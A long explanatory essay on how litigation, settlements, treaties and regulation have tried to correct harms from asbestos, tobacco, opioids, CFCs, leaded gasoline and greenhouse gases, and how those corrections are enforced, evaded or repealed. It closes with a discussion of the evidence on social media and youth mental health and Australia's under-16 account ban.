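Congress wrote the Manville approach into bankruptcy law in 1994. Under Section 524(g), a judge can send all asbestos claims against a company to a trust, including those of people who are not yet ill. The judge appoints a representative for these people, but 75 per cent of current claimants must vote for the plan. As RAND points out, this voting rule gives the most power to law firms with many clients, and by the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of new claimants did not have cancer. GAO reported in 2011 that about 60 trusts had paid roughly $17.5 billion, and that the typical trust paid 25 per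 cent of a claim's value.

Companies and some plaintiffs' lawyers had also tried to settle future claims through class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in a similar position. The US Supreme Court rejected two such settlements, in 1997 and 1999. In the first case, people who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while people who might fall ill later needed the money to last. Many future victims did not know they had been exposed, so they could hardly object.

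### Why smokers lost for forty years

The first American lawsuit against a cigarette maker over a smoker's illness came in 1954. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the industry boasted for more than forty years that it had never lost a case. The companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer, and they also relied on assumption of risk, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts a danger cannot claim damages for it later. These arguments were hard to reconcile, since the companies called the danger unproven while claiming that smokers had knowingly accepted it. But jurors had little sympathy for people who kept smoking, and after 1966 the companies could also point to the warning on every pack.

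The tobacco companies also wore plaintiffs down. They refused to settle, questioned witnesses for weeks and appealed whatever they lost. A lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money.

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since she was a teenager, died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, though it found her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court let parts of the case continue, including the fraud claim, but her family dropped the case that year because their lawyers could not afford another trial.

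### What changed in the 1990s

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. Other states followed. *A Complex Achievement* describes how these suits moved attention from the smoker's responsibility to the companies' conduct. The states had not chosen to smoke, so assumption of risk was a much weaker defence against them. They also had the money to keep litigating, especially with private lawyers working for contingency fees.

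The states could also avoid having to prove what made any one patient ill. If smoking causes 41 per cent of the heart disease among smokers, no single patient can show that smoking was probably to blame, but smoking still accounts for about 41 per cent of what the state spends on treating smokers with heart disease.

Evidence from inside the industry came out at about the same time. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on Brown & Williamson's files, secretly copied about 4,000 pages, which reached newspapers and researchers in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, testified the following year about what its executives knew about nicotine. Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. The state settled in May 1998, near the end of the trial, for more than $6 billion.

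### The Master Settlement Agreement

Minnesota, Mississippi, Florida and Texas settled separately. The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers in November 1998, and dozens of smaller companies joined later. The states gave up their claims for health costs, but individual smokers could still sue, as the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* explains. In return, the companies agreed to:

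- pay the states every year in perpetuity, an estimated $206 billion in the first 25 years
- stop using billboards, cartoons and branded merchandise, and stop aiming advertisements at children
- close three trade groups, including the research council that had grown out of their 1954 committee
- put their internal documents from the lawsuits online
- pay for a $250 million foundation and $1.45 billion of public education about tobacco

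The leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement. Including the four separate agreements, the payments came to about $246 billion over 25 years, or just under $10 billion a year. Americans were buying about 22 billion packs a year, so the payments worked out to roughly 45 cents a pack, and the states had in effect imposed a tax that smokers paid.

The settlement worked as a tax. The 45-cent increase was about a fifth of the price of a pack, and economists usually find that a 10 per cent price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4 per cent, which implies a fall of about 8 per cent. Americans smoked about 6 per cent fewer cigarettes in 1999 than in 1998, though sales had already been declining. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 22 per cent in 2003. Schlinger, a lawyer for the national association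 of attorneys general, credited the settlement in 2018 with leading the way to such reductions. States also raised their own tobacco taxes in those years, so the settlement deserves only part of the credit. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the new foundation's advertisements accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

The annual settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so states lose money when people stop smoking. The companies may have wanted this. Slides by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2020) list among the companies' goals payments over time that they could cover by raising prices, and state help in imposing costs on rivals that had not settled. Some states sold bonds backed by the future payments and spent the money at once. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion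 bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than thirty states asked the court to reduce the bond.

States could also spend the settlement money on anything. In most recent years they have spent less than 3 per cent of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking or helping people quit.

### The racketeering judgment of 2006

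The US Justice Department brought its own case against the main cigarette companies in 1999, under a law that Congress had written mainly against organised crime. In August 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. She found that they had lied about the dangers of smoking, about nicotine and about "light" cigarettes, which were no safer than ordinary ones.

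The remedies were small by comparison. The government had wanted the companies to surrender $280 billion in past profits, but in 2005 an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar", extended the companies' duty to publish documents and ordered them to issue corrections. The companies disputed the wording for years, and the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

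### The opioid settlements

Thousands of American cities, counties and states sued opioid makers, wholesalers and pharmacies. In this table, the maximum payments for every company but Purdue come from National Opioid Settlements (2024), the official site for several of the agreements.

| Company | Maximum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest wholesalers | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | Up to 9 years |
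| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | $3.34 billion, plus overdose medicine or cash | 13 years |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | Up to 6 years |
| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years |
| Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family | At least $7.4 billion | 15 years |

WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma’s settlement by the numbers* (2026) puts all opioid settlements since 2019 at about $57.8 billion. To avoid repeating the tobacco settlement, negotiators of the 2021 and 2022 agreements required governments to spend at least 85 per cent of the money on reducing the epidemic. The amounts also do not rise with opioid sales.

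Purdue took longer, filing for bankruptcy in 2019 and having its first plan rejected 5–4 by the Supreme Court in 2024. That plan would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits although they had not gone bankrupt themselves. Congress has expressly allowed such protection for some related parties, but only in asbestos cases. Under the final plan, people and governments that refuse the payments can still sue the family. More than 99 per cent of voting creditors supported it, and a judge approved it in November 2025 while conceding that it "is not perfect", according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025).

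The plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers will pay at least $6.5 billion of the total, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, has replaced Purdue. Knoa still makes opioids but may not market them, and an independent monitor oversees how it supplies them, as the California Attorney General announced.

State and local governments reported spending or committing about $3.7 billion of opioid settlement money in 2025. KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* reports that Connecticut's $59 million housing programme requires participants to have a verified addiction, while New Brunswick, New Jersey, put $520,000 into general "homeless services" and described the money as a budget offset. Camden, also in New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, and CBS News' *Dubious buys raise alarm over local control of opioid cash* lists other examples. The 85 per cent rule was an improvement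 on the 1998 tobacco settlement, but it is weak if nobody checks the spending. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) describes New York agencies passing responsibility for those checks to one another.

### Compensation

Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent some $70 billion on them:

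| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |
| Defence costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and expenses | $19 billion | 27% |

Claimants received about $41,000 each on average, though people with mesothelioma received much more than most. The share of spending that reached claimants had hardly improved since 1983, when an earlier RAND study found that they received 37 cents of each dollar. Workers' compensation schemes have much lower overheads.

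The money also went to many claimants who did not have cancer and could still carry on their daily lives. The legal time limit pushed them to file early or lose the right to claim. Some courts let people register a claim and wait until they became ill. Joanne Doroshow of the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that defends injury lawsuits, blamed decades of industry cover-ups for the disaster behind the claims. That is a good answer to complaints about the number of claims, but it does not justify spending most of the money on the legal process. Congress considered at least 15 reform bills and passed none. A proposed national fund of about $140 billion failed in the Senate in 2006.

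Victims did worse in the later settlements. Smokers received nothing from the 1998 agreement and paid for it through higher prices. Purdue's plan reserves roughly $850 million for individuals. People who can show that they, or a relative who died, were prescribed the company's opioids are expected to receive at most about $16,000 each. The other major opioid settlements pay individuals nothing.

### Deterrence

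A company deciding whether to sell a dangerous product will care about lawsuits only if it expects to pay for a large part of the harm:

expected cost per dollar of harm = share of victims who win × discount for delay

If half of the victims win full damages forty years after the sale, and the company discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, each dollar of harm costs the company about 7 cents at the time of sale. Usually far fewer than half sue. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians made ill by tobacco ever sued. It multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay one woman $28 billion in punitive damages. The arithmetic was sensible, but the judge cut the award to $28 million, and a second jury later set it at $13.8 million. In 2007 the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for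 injuries to people outside the case.

American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 40,000 in 1990, while most uses were still legal. Lawsuits probably contributed, along with stricter workplace rules and publicity about cancer. The decline came too late to protect people like Borel. The lawsuits later spread to companies with little responsibility for the exposure, and at least 8,400 companies had been sued by 2002. As Carroll and colleagues observe, business leaders who think liability has little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it.

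The Sacklers took $10.7 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2018, and nearly half of it went to taxes. In cash terms, they will pay back somewhat more than they kept from those years, but the payments are spread over 15 years, and the family was already rich before 2008. Prosecutors charged no individuals in the federal investigation that led to Purdue's most recent guilty plea. Another owner could reasonably conclude that the risk was worth taking.

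Settlements can also change conduct directly. The three wholesalers must set up a clearinghouse that combines their opioid shipment data, so that a pharmacy can no longer hide a huge order by splitting it among suppliers. The DEA had collected shipment data for years but had not combined it quickly enough.

### Disclosure

The best argument for these lawsuits is that they uncovered facts that regulators never obtained. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The FDA had no general authority over cigarettes until 2009, so it could not demand the companies' files. Historians know about Brown & Williamson's "Doubt is our product" paper, and much else about the tobacco campaign, because of leaks and lawsuits. Lawyers suing social media and chatbot companies are now using discovery in the same way.

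Researchers can use the documents long after the case ends. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, for example, draws on the tobacco archive to reconstruct how company scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated what they told an expert committee on safer cigarettes. Some files remain closed because the companies claim legal privilege. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes that Japan Tobacco was not part of the 1998 agreement, so it did not have to open its files.

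Purdue and the Sacklers must publish more than 30 million documents. The documents to be released under an earlier version of the deal included confidential legal communications about the FDA's approval of OxyContin (New York Attorney General, 2021). If the final release also includes them, it may show who wrote the label's claim about abuse.

Lawsuits do not always make evidence public, however, because most cases settle and the parties often agree to keep the evidence secret. Kentucky settled with Purdue in 2015, and the sworn testimony of Richard Sackler, a former president of the company, stayed sealed until 2019, after a news organisation went to court to obtain it. In a similar settlement in 1933, Johns-Manville paid eleven workers who had asbestosis a total of about $30,000, and in exchange their lawyer promised not to bring any more such cases. If even one of the eleven cases had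 gone to trial, other workers might have learned of the danger three years before Borel started work.

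## How corrections are enforced, evaded and repealed

A court, legislature or treaty conference can order companies to stop doing harm, but companies can break a ban in secret or move their sales to countries without one. Judges can also overturn a rule, or a later government can repeal it.

### The return of CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol reported that they had stopped making CFCs by 2010. CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, kept leaking from old buildings and equipment. Scientists expected these emissions to shrink as the stock ran down. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen.

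The concentration of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, so the increase was easy to miss. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 1.74 per cent of the gas each year, and emissions replace part of that loss:

yearly fall in concentration = share destroyed − share replaced by emissions

- 2002–2012: 1.74% − 0.89% = 0.85%
- mid-2015 to mid-2017: 1.74% − 1.34% = 0.40%

Monitoring stations measured how fast the amount of the gas in the atmosphere fell, which shows how much of the lost gas new emissions must have replaced. A fuller model estimated emissions at about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016.

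Changing winds in the stratosphere can also slow the destruction of the gas, and Montzka and colleagues calculated that this might explain up to half of the apparent increase. But the winds could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent. Old foam was an unlikely explanation because it would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. If demolition were releasing the gas from foam, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions had fallen. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

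Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. In autumn, winds carry pollution there from eastern Asia. After 2012, but not before, air with high levels of other industrial gases from that region also had high levels of CFC-11.

Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to eastern China to record individual plumes of polluted air. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined these readings with weather models to work out where the plumes had started. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase in emissions at around 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Campaigners investigating on the ground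 in 2018 had found foam makers widely using the banned gas, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from the US agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these estimates:

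| Period | World (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The increase in CFC-11 emissions took about five years to discover and publish, and emissions returned to their earlier level roughly a year after that. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) thought tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline. Publicity may explain only part of it, because production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the first paper came out in May 2018.

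Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so inspections alone would have made the problem look minor. Eastern China accounted for only about 60 per cent of the global fall, and nobody has located the rest because large areas have no station nearby. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists who run the second network, said in a 2021 University of Bristol statement that the treaty's members were extending measurements to key regions.

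The illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock in foam and equipment, from which it will leak for many years. Montzka and colleagues still expect limited damage to the ozone layer if production stays low.

### The last markets for leaded gasoline

No worldwide treaty banned leaded gasoline, so makers of the lead additive could keep selling it abroad as rich countries gave it up. Many poorer countries had old refineries that relied on lead. By the 2000s the main Western supplier was Octel, which renamed itself Innospec in 2006.

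In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington, and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London. The company had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying its leaded fuel additive. In Iraq it had also paid officials to make sure a rival, lead-free additive failed a field test. Innospec agreed to pay about $40 million to American and British authorities, and in 2014 a London court sent two of its former chief executives to prison.

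In 2002 the UN Environment Programme formed a partnership with governments, campaign groups and companies to end the use of leaded gasoline. Ipieca, an oil industry association, describes itself as a founding member in *The global end of leaded petrol*. According to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline when the partnership began, and it helped 86 of them stop. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded gasoline in 2006. Many countries there imported their fuel, so they could switch by ordering unleaded gasoline instead of rebuilding refineries.

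Atieno, writing for ScienceAfrica, lists Iraq, Yemen, Myanmar, North Korea and Afghanistan among the countries that took longest to phase out leaded gasoline. Algeria was the last, ending sales at its filling stations in July 2021, 25 years after the final American ban. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. The figures come from a study UNEP commissioned and are rough because many countries never measured the harm.

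Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel and are now the largest source of lead in American air. The usual grade contains up to 2.12 grams of lead per gallon, nearly twice what American regulators allowed in leaded car gasoline in 1982. EPA formally found in October 2023 that the aircraft's emissions endanger public health, and the aviation industry aims to replace the fuel by the end of 2030.

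### The American asbestos ban

In July 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a rule banning most asbestos products in stages through 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had upheld Clarence Borel's award, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The judges held that EPA had to show why each milder option, such as labels or limits on particular uses, was inadequate. They also faulted the agency for not properly considering the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes without asbestos, which might stop cars less well and cause more road deaths.

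EPA estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths over 13 years and cost $450–800 million, or about $2–4 million per death. The cost was much higher for some products. The judges calculated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43–76 million per death avoided, and remarked that toothpicks killed more people than several of the banned products would.

The delay between exposure and illness made the ban look worse on this test. The judges wanted EPA to discount deaths based on when people fell ill instead of when they breathed the dust. At 3 per cent a year, a death forty years away counts as 0.31 of a death today. The judges also refused to let EPA rely on deaths avoided after 2000, which it had not quantified, although most illnesses from exposure in the 1990s would appear after that date.

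The judges had a reasonable objection to the pipe ban, but they required a level of analysis that EPA hardly had the resources to repeat for one product after another. EPA barely used this power again until Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. The rule covers filters in chlorine plants, some gaskets and brake parts, and gives some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Industry groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, while asbestos victims' advocates argued that it was too weak. In June 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan a month later. The rule stayed in force while the legal challenge continued.

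### The finding on greenhouse gases

In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. Two years later EPA formally determined that these gases threaten public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave EPA the legal basis to limit emissions from new cars and trucks.

EPA repealed the 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles since the 2012 model year. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency's case was mainly legal. EPA argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change, citing Supreme Court decisions from 2022 and 2024 that narrowed agencies' powers. EPA therefore did not need to show that the science had changed. The US National Academies had reported in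 September 2025 that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

*Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), an article on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that the repeal will have difficulty in court. Its author sympathises with EPA's reading of the Act and once drafted a brief defending it, but he points out that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and that its 2024 decision expressly left earlier interpretations of statutes in place. That objection is strong in a lower court, but the Supreme Court could still overrule its own precedent.

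Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued over the repeal of the climate finding in February 2026, and a coalition that included 24 states followed in March. On 5 October a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursued their case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The panel did not decide whether the repeal is lawful.

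Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal left separate fuel-economy rules and limits on power plants untouched. But Congress had already cut the fines for breaking the fuel-economy rules to zero in 2025. *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux* (Danish, Fleming and Schultz, 2026) reports that EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants on 14 September 2026. States and cities challenged the power plant repeal on 1 October.

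### Cuts to smoking and lead programmes

A government can also leave a law in place and dismiss the people who carry it out. On 1 April 2025 the US health department began laying off about 10,000 employees. The cuts closed CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had supported telephone lines for people trying to quit and run a national advertising campaign featuring former smokers. They also removed the CDC team that helped states and cities find children with lead poisoning.

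Milwaukee asked the CDC's lead poisoning team for help after lead paint in its schools poisoned children, but the CDC declined because it no longer had the staff. In 2023 the same team had helped investigate applesauce pouches whose cinnamon contained lead, after routine blood tests in North Carolina revealed the first cases.

In June 2025 the department called back several hundred CDC employees, including staff from the lead programme. On 1 July, in a case brought by 19 states and the District of Columbia, Melissa DuBose, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled that the cuts were probably unlawful because Congress had assigned the department duties it could not abandon. She temporarily barred further layoffs in several units, including CDC and the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco centre. A week later, in a separate case, the Supreme Court let layoffs across the government go ahead but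 did not decide whether any agency's plan was legal.

A court order can protect jobs for a time, but it is a poor way to keep a programme running, because experienced staff find other work and states cannot plan around money that may stop. The harm from a missed case of lead poisoning will appear years later in a child's schoolwork, and probably nobody will connect it with a layoff.

### Why some corrections lasted

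| Correction | Who could detect a breach or a return of the harm | Whether businesses gained from keeping it | What undoing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out | Scientists in many countries, from air samples | Yes, makers of substitutes | Governments leaving or rewriting a treaty |
| End of leaded gasoline for cars | Anyone who tests the fuel | Yes, refiners and car makers that had switched | New supplies of lead and cars that can use it |
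| US asbestos ban of 1989 | Workplace and customs inspectors | Some makers of substitutes | One court judgment |
| US greenhouse gas finding | Scientists in many countries | Some, but oil and coal producers lost | A new agency rule that survives in court |
| Federal smoking and lead programmes | Partly the programmes themselves | Few | Dismissal notices |

Independent monitoring mattered most for CFC-11, because official production reports had shown nothing wrong. But monitoring helps only if someone is obliged to respond. The Montreal Protocol required China to keep CFC production at zero, and the treaty's fund had paid it about $150 million to close its factories, so other members had good grounds to complain. Carbon dioxide measurements are at least as good, yet EPA still repealed its endangerment finding.

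Makers of legal substitutes also lose customers to illegal CFCs. After the 2018 discovery, EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon producers, called for further investigation and prompt action, though it thought the effect on ozone recovery would be insignificant even if emissions continued. Montzka and colleagues were more concerned, citing an estimate that emissions at the 2002–2016 rate would have added 300 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air by 2100, compared with less than 60 from the actual episode.

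A correction can last without a worldwide treaty, as the phase-out of leaded gasoline did. Once refiners had new equipment and nearly every car had a catalytic converter, hardly anyone would have gained from bringing lead back. However, the CFC and lead phase-outs were also cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels, and cheap rules attract fewer attempts at repeal. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of low cost from the effects of monitoring or treaties.

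### Repeal as a safeguard

Rules that are hard to repeal are also hard to correct when they are wrong. American officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 within about three months, but the warning on saccharin packets, first required in 1977, stayed until Congress removed it in 2000. Voters also have a legitimate interest in being able to reverse policies they dislike, including ones based on sound science, because science alone does not determine how much a benefit is worth.

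This argument works best when mistakes show up quickly. If a government wrongly repeals a limit on asbestos dust, the extra deaths will not reveal the mistake for decades, and by then the officials responsible will have left.

In 1983 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about car safety rules, that an agency must justify repealing a rule with reasons and evidence, much as it must justify adopting one. A legislature could go further and require an agency to keep measuring exposure and illness for a fixed period after a repeal. A new government could still change the rule, and its successors would have the evidence to judge whether the change was a mistake. Dismissing the staff who take these measurements makes that judgement harder, whether or not the repeal was right.

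## Harms from technologies that carry information: the case of social media

A *Washington Post* reporter told Americans about thalidomide, and a television documentary led Britain to tighten its limits on asbestos. Neither product affected how people got the news. Any harms from social media may be harder to correct, because many people learn about the world through the product that may be harming them.

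A platform's owner can hide criticism or make it less prominent. Even if the owner does neither, software that ranks posts by how strongly people react may show users little about a slow, complicated harm. Years of heavy use might also weaken the attention or trust that people need to judge a warning. And researchers need the company's records to find out what people saw, because every user sees a different feed.

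Facebook has openly used its control over what users see against a government. In February 2021 it blocked news in Australia for about a week to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers. Some health departments' pages also disappeared. The government amended the bill, and Facebook restored the news. There is much less public evidence that platforms quietly hide stories about their own harms, though outsiders have few ways to check.

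### Cigarette advertising in magazines

Magazines that depended on cigarette advertising are a partial precedent for social media. Okie reported in *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* that the *Ladies' Home Journal* had cut every reference to smoking from an article it had commissioned on women's health. *The New Republic* decided not to print an article it had commissioned on cigarette advertising's influence on the press. The editors denied that advertising was the reason, and nobody can tell from individual cases whether it was.

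Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, looked for a pattern in 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. They calculated the chance that a magazine would publish an article on the risks of smoking in a given year:

| | Without cigarette advertisements | With cigarette advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| All magazines | 11.9% | 8.3% |
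| Women's magazines | 11.7% | 5.0% |

For all magazines together, the difference could have been due to chance. It was clearer for women's magazines, where the odds of covering the subject were 87 per cent lower after adjusting for other influences. The unadjusted percentages imply a reduction of only about 60 per cent, so part of that estimate depends on the adjustment. Warner and colleagues also compared magazines by the share of their advertising income that came from cigarettes. A magazine with the average share, 6 per cent, was 38 per cent less likely to cover the risks than one with none.

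Editors who disliked smoking might have both refused the advertisements and commissioned the articles, so advertising money may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a producer can reduce coverage of a harm without owning the press. Readers still got the news from other magazines, newspapers and television. Warner and his colleagues could count the articles because every subscriber to a magazine received the same pages and libraries kept copies, but nobody can do that with a personal feed.

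### Data that only the companies hold

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and American officials. In one company survey, about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for the other 11 problems in the survey, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey measured what teenagers believed about Instagram, which may differ from its actual effect. The public learned about this research within a couple of years, whereas tobacco companies kept theirs secret for decades.

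According to court filings made public in November 2025, Facebook ran a study in 2020 that was closer to an experiment, in which people who stopped using the site for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company, since renamed Meta, had ended the project. It said the method was flawed because participants already expected Facebook to be bad for them. The objection is reasonable, but outside researchers could not repeat the study with better methods because they lacked the company's data.

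Researchers' access to data has also worsened in some respects. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers. The data a company chooses to share can also be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its American users.

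The EU now gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can use the Digital Services Act to demand internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data must be used to study risks such as damage to young people's mental health. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This access is valuable, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody made when teenagers first got smartphones.

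### The dispute over cause

The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2011 to 29 per cent in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media, along with the loss of unsupervised play. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, answered that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. Young people who are already unhappy may also spend more time online, which would produce a correlation between time online and depression.

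In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which implies a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objected that their analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television. In 2022 he, Jean Twenge and two colleagues reanalysed some of the data and found correlations of up to roughly 0.2 for girls' use of social media.

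Those numbers are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose that half of all girls are heavy users and half are light users, that well-being follows a bell curve, and that we count the worst-off tenth of girls as unwell:

| Correlation | Heavy users who are unwell | Light users who are unwell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 13.5% | 6.5% |

At the higher correlation, heavy users are about twice as likely to be unwell, which would be a serious public health problem if social media were the cause.

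Experiments can test that. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election, in a study of about 35,000 adult users that Meta helped to run. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed studies lasting a day with studies lasting weeks, and that the longer ones tended to show a benefit.

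Experiments on individuals also have a problem similar to the one with Robert Kehoe's comparison groups. A girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it still lives among people who use it, and may miss out on their plans. So the experiment cannot show what would happen if they all stopped. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem by studying Facebook's spread from one American college to another between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. This is some of the best evidence of harm, but it concerns an early Facebook without endless video, and students older than the children governments now want to protect.

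The timing of changes in young people's distress now supports Haidt's argument less well than it did. Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online* points out that young Australians' reported distress has fallen sharply since 2022, although they kept using social media. This does not rule out harm from social media, because other influences may have improved. But other influences may also have contributed to the earlier rise in distress, so its timing does not prove that social media caused it.

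Official bodies have not declared social media a cause of the rise. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could conclude it was safe enough for children. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. The same evidence could support both statements because the Surgeon General was asking for proof of safety, while the committee was asking for proof of harm.

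### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted without waiting for an answer. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but platforms could originally be fined up to A$49.5 million. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* gives the maximum as A$99 million by November 2026.

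The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed families just before the law took effect and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. But many children use social media without an account, and the share using it in any way dropped by much less, from 85.9 per cent to 81.5. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and more parents did not know what their children were using.

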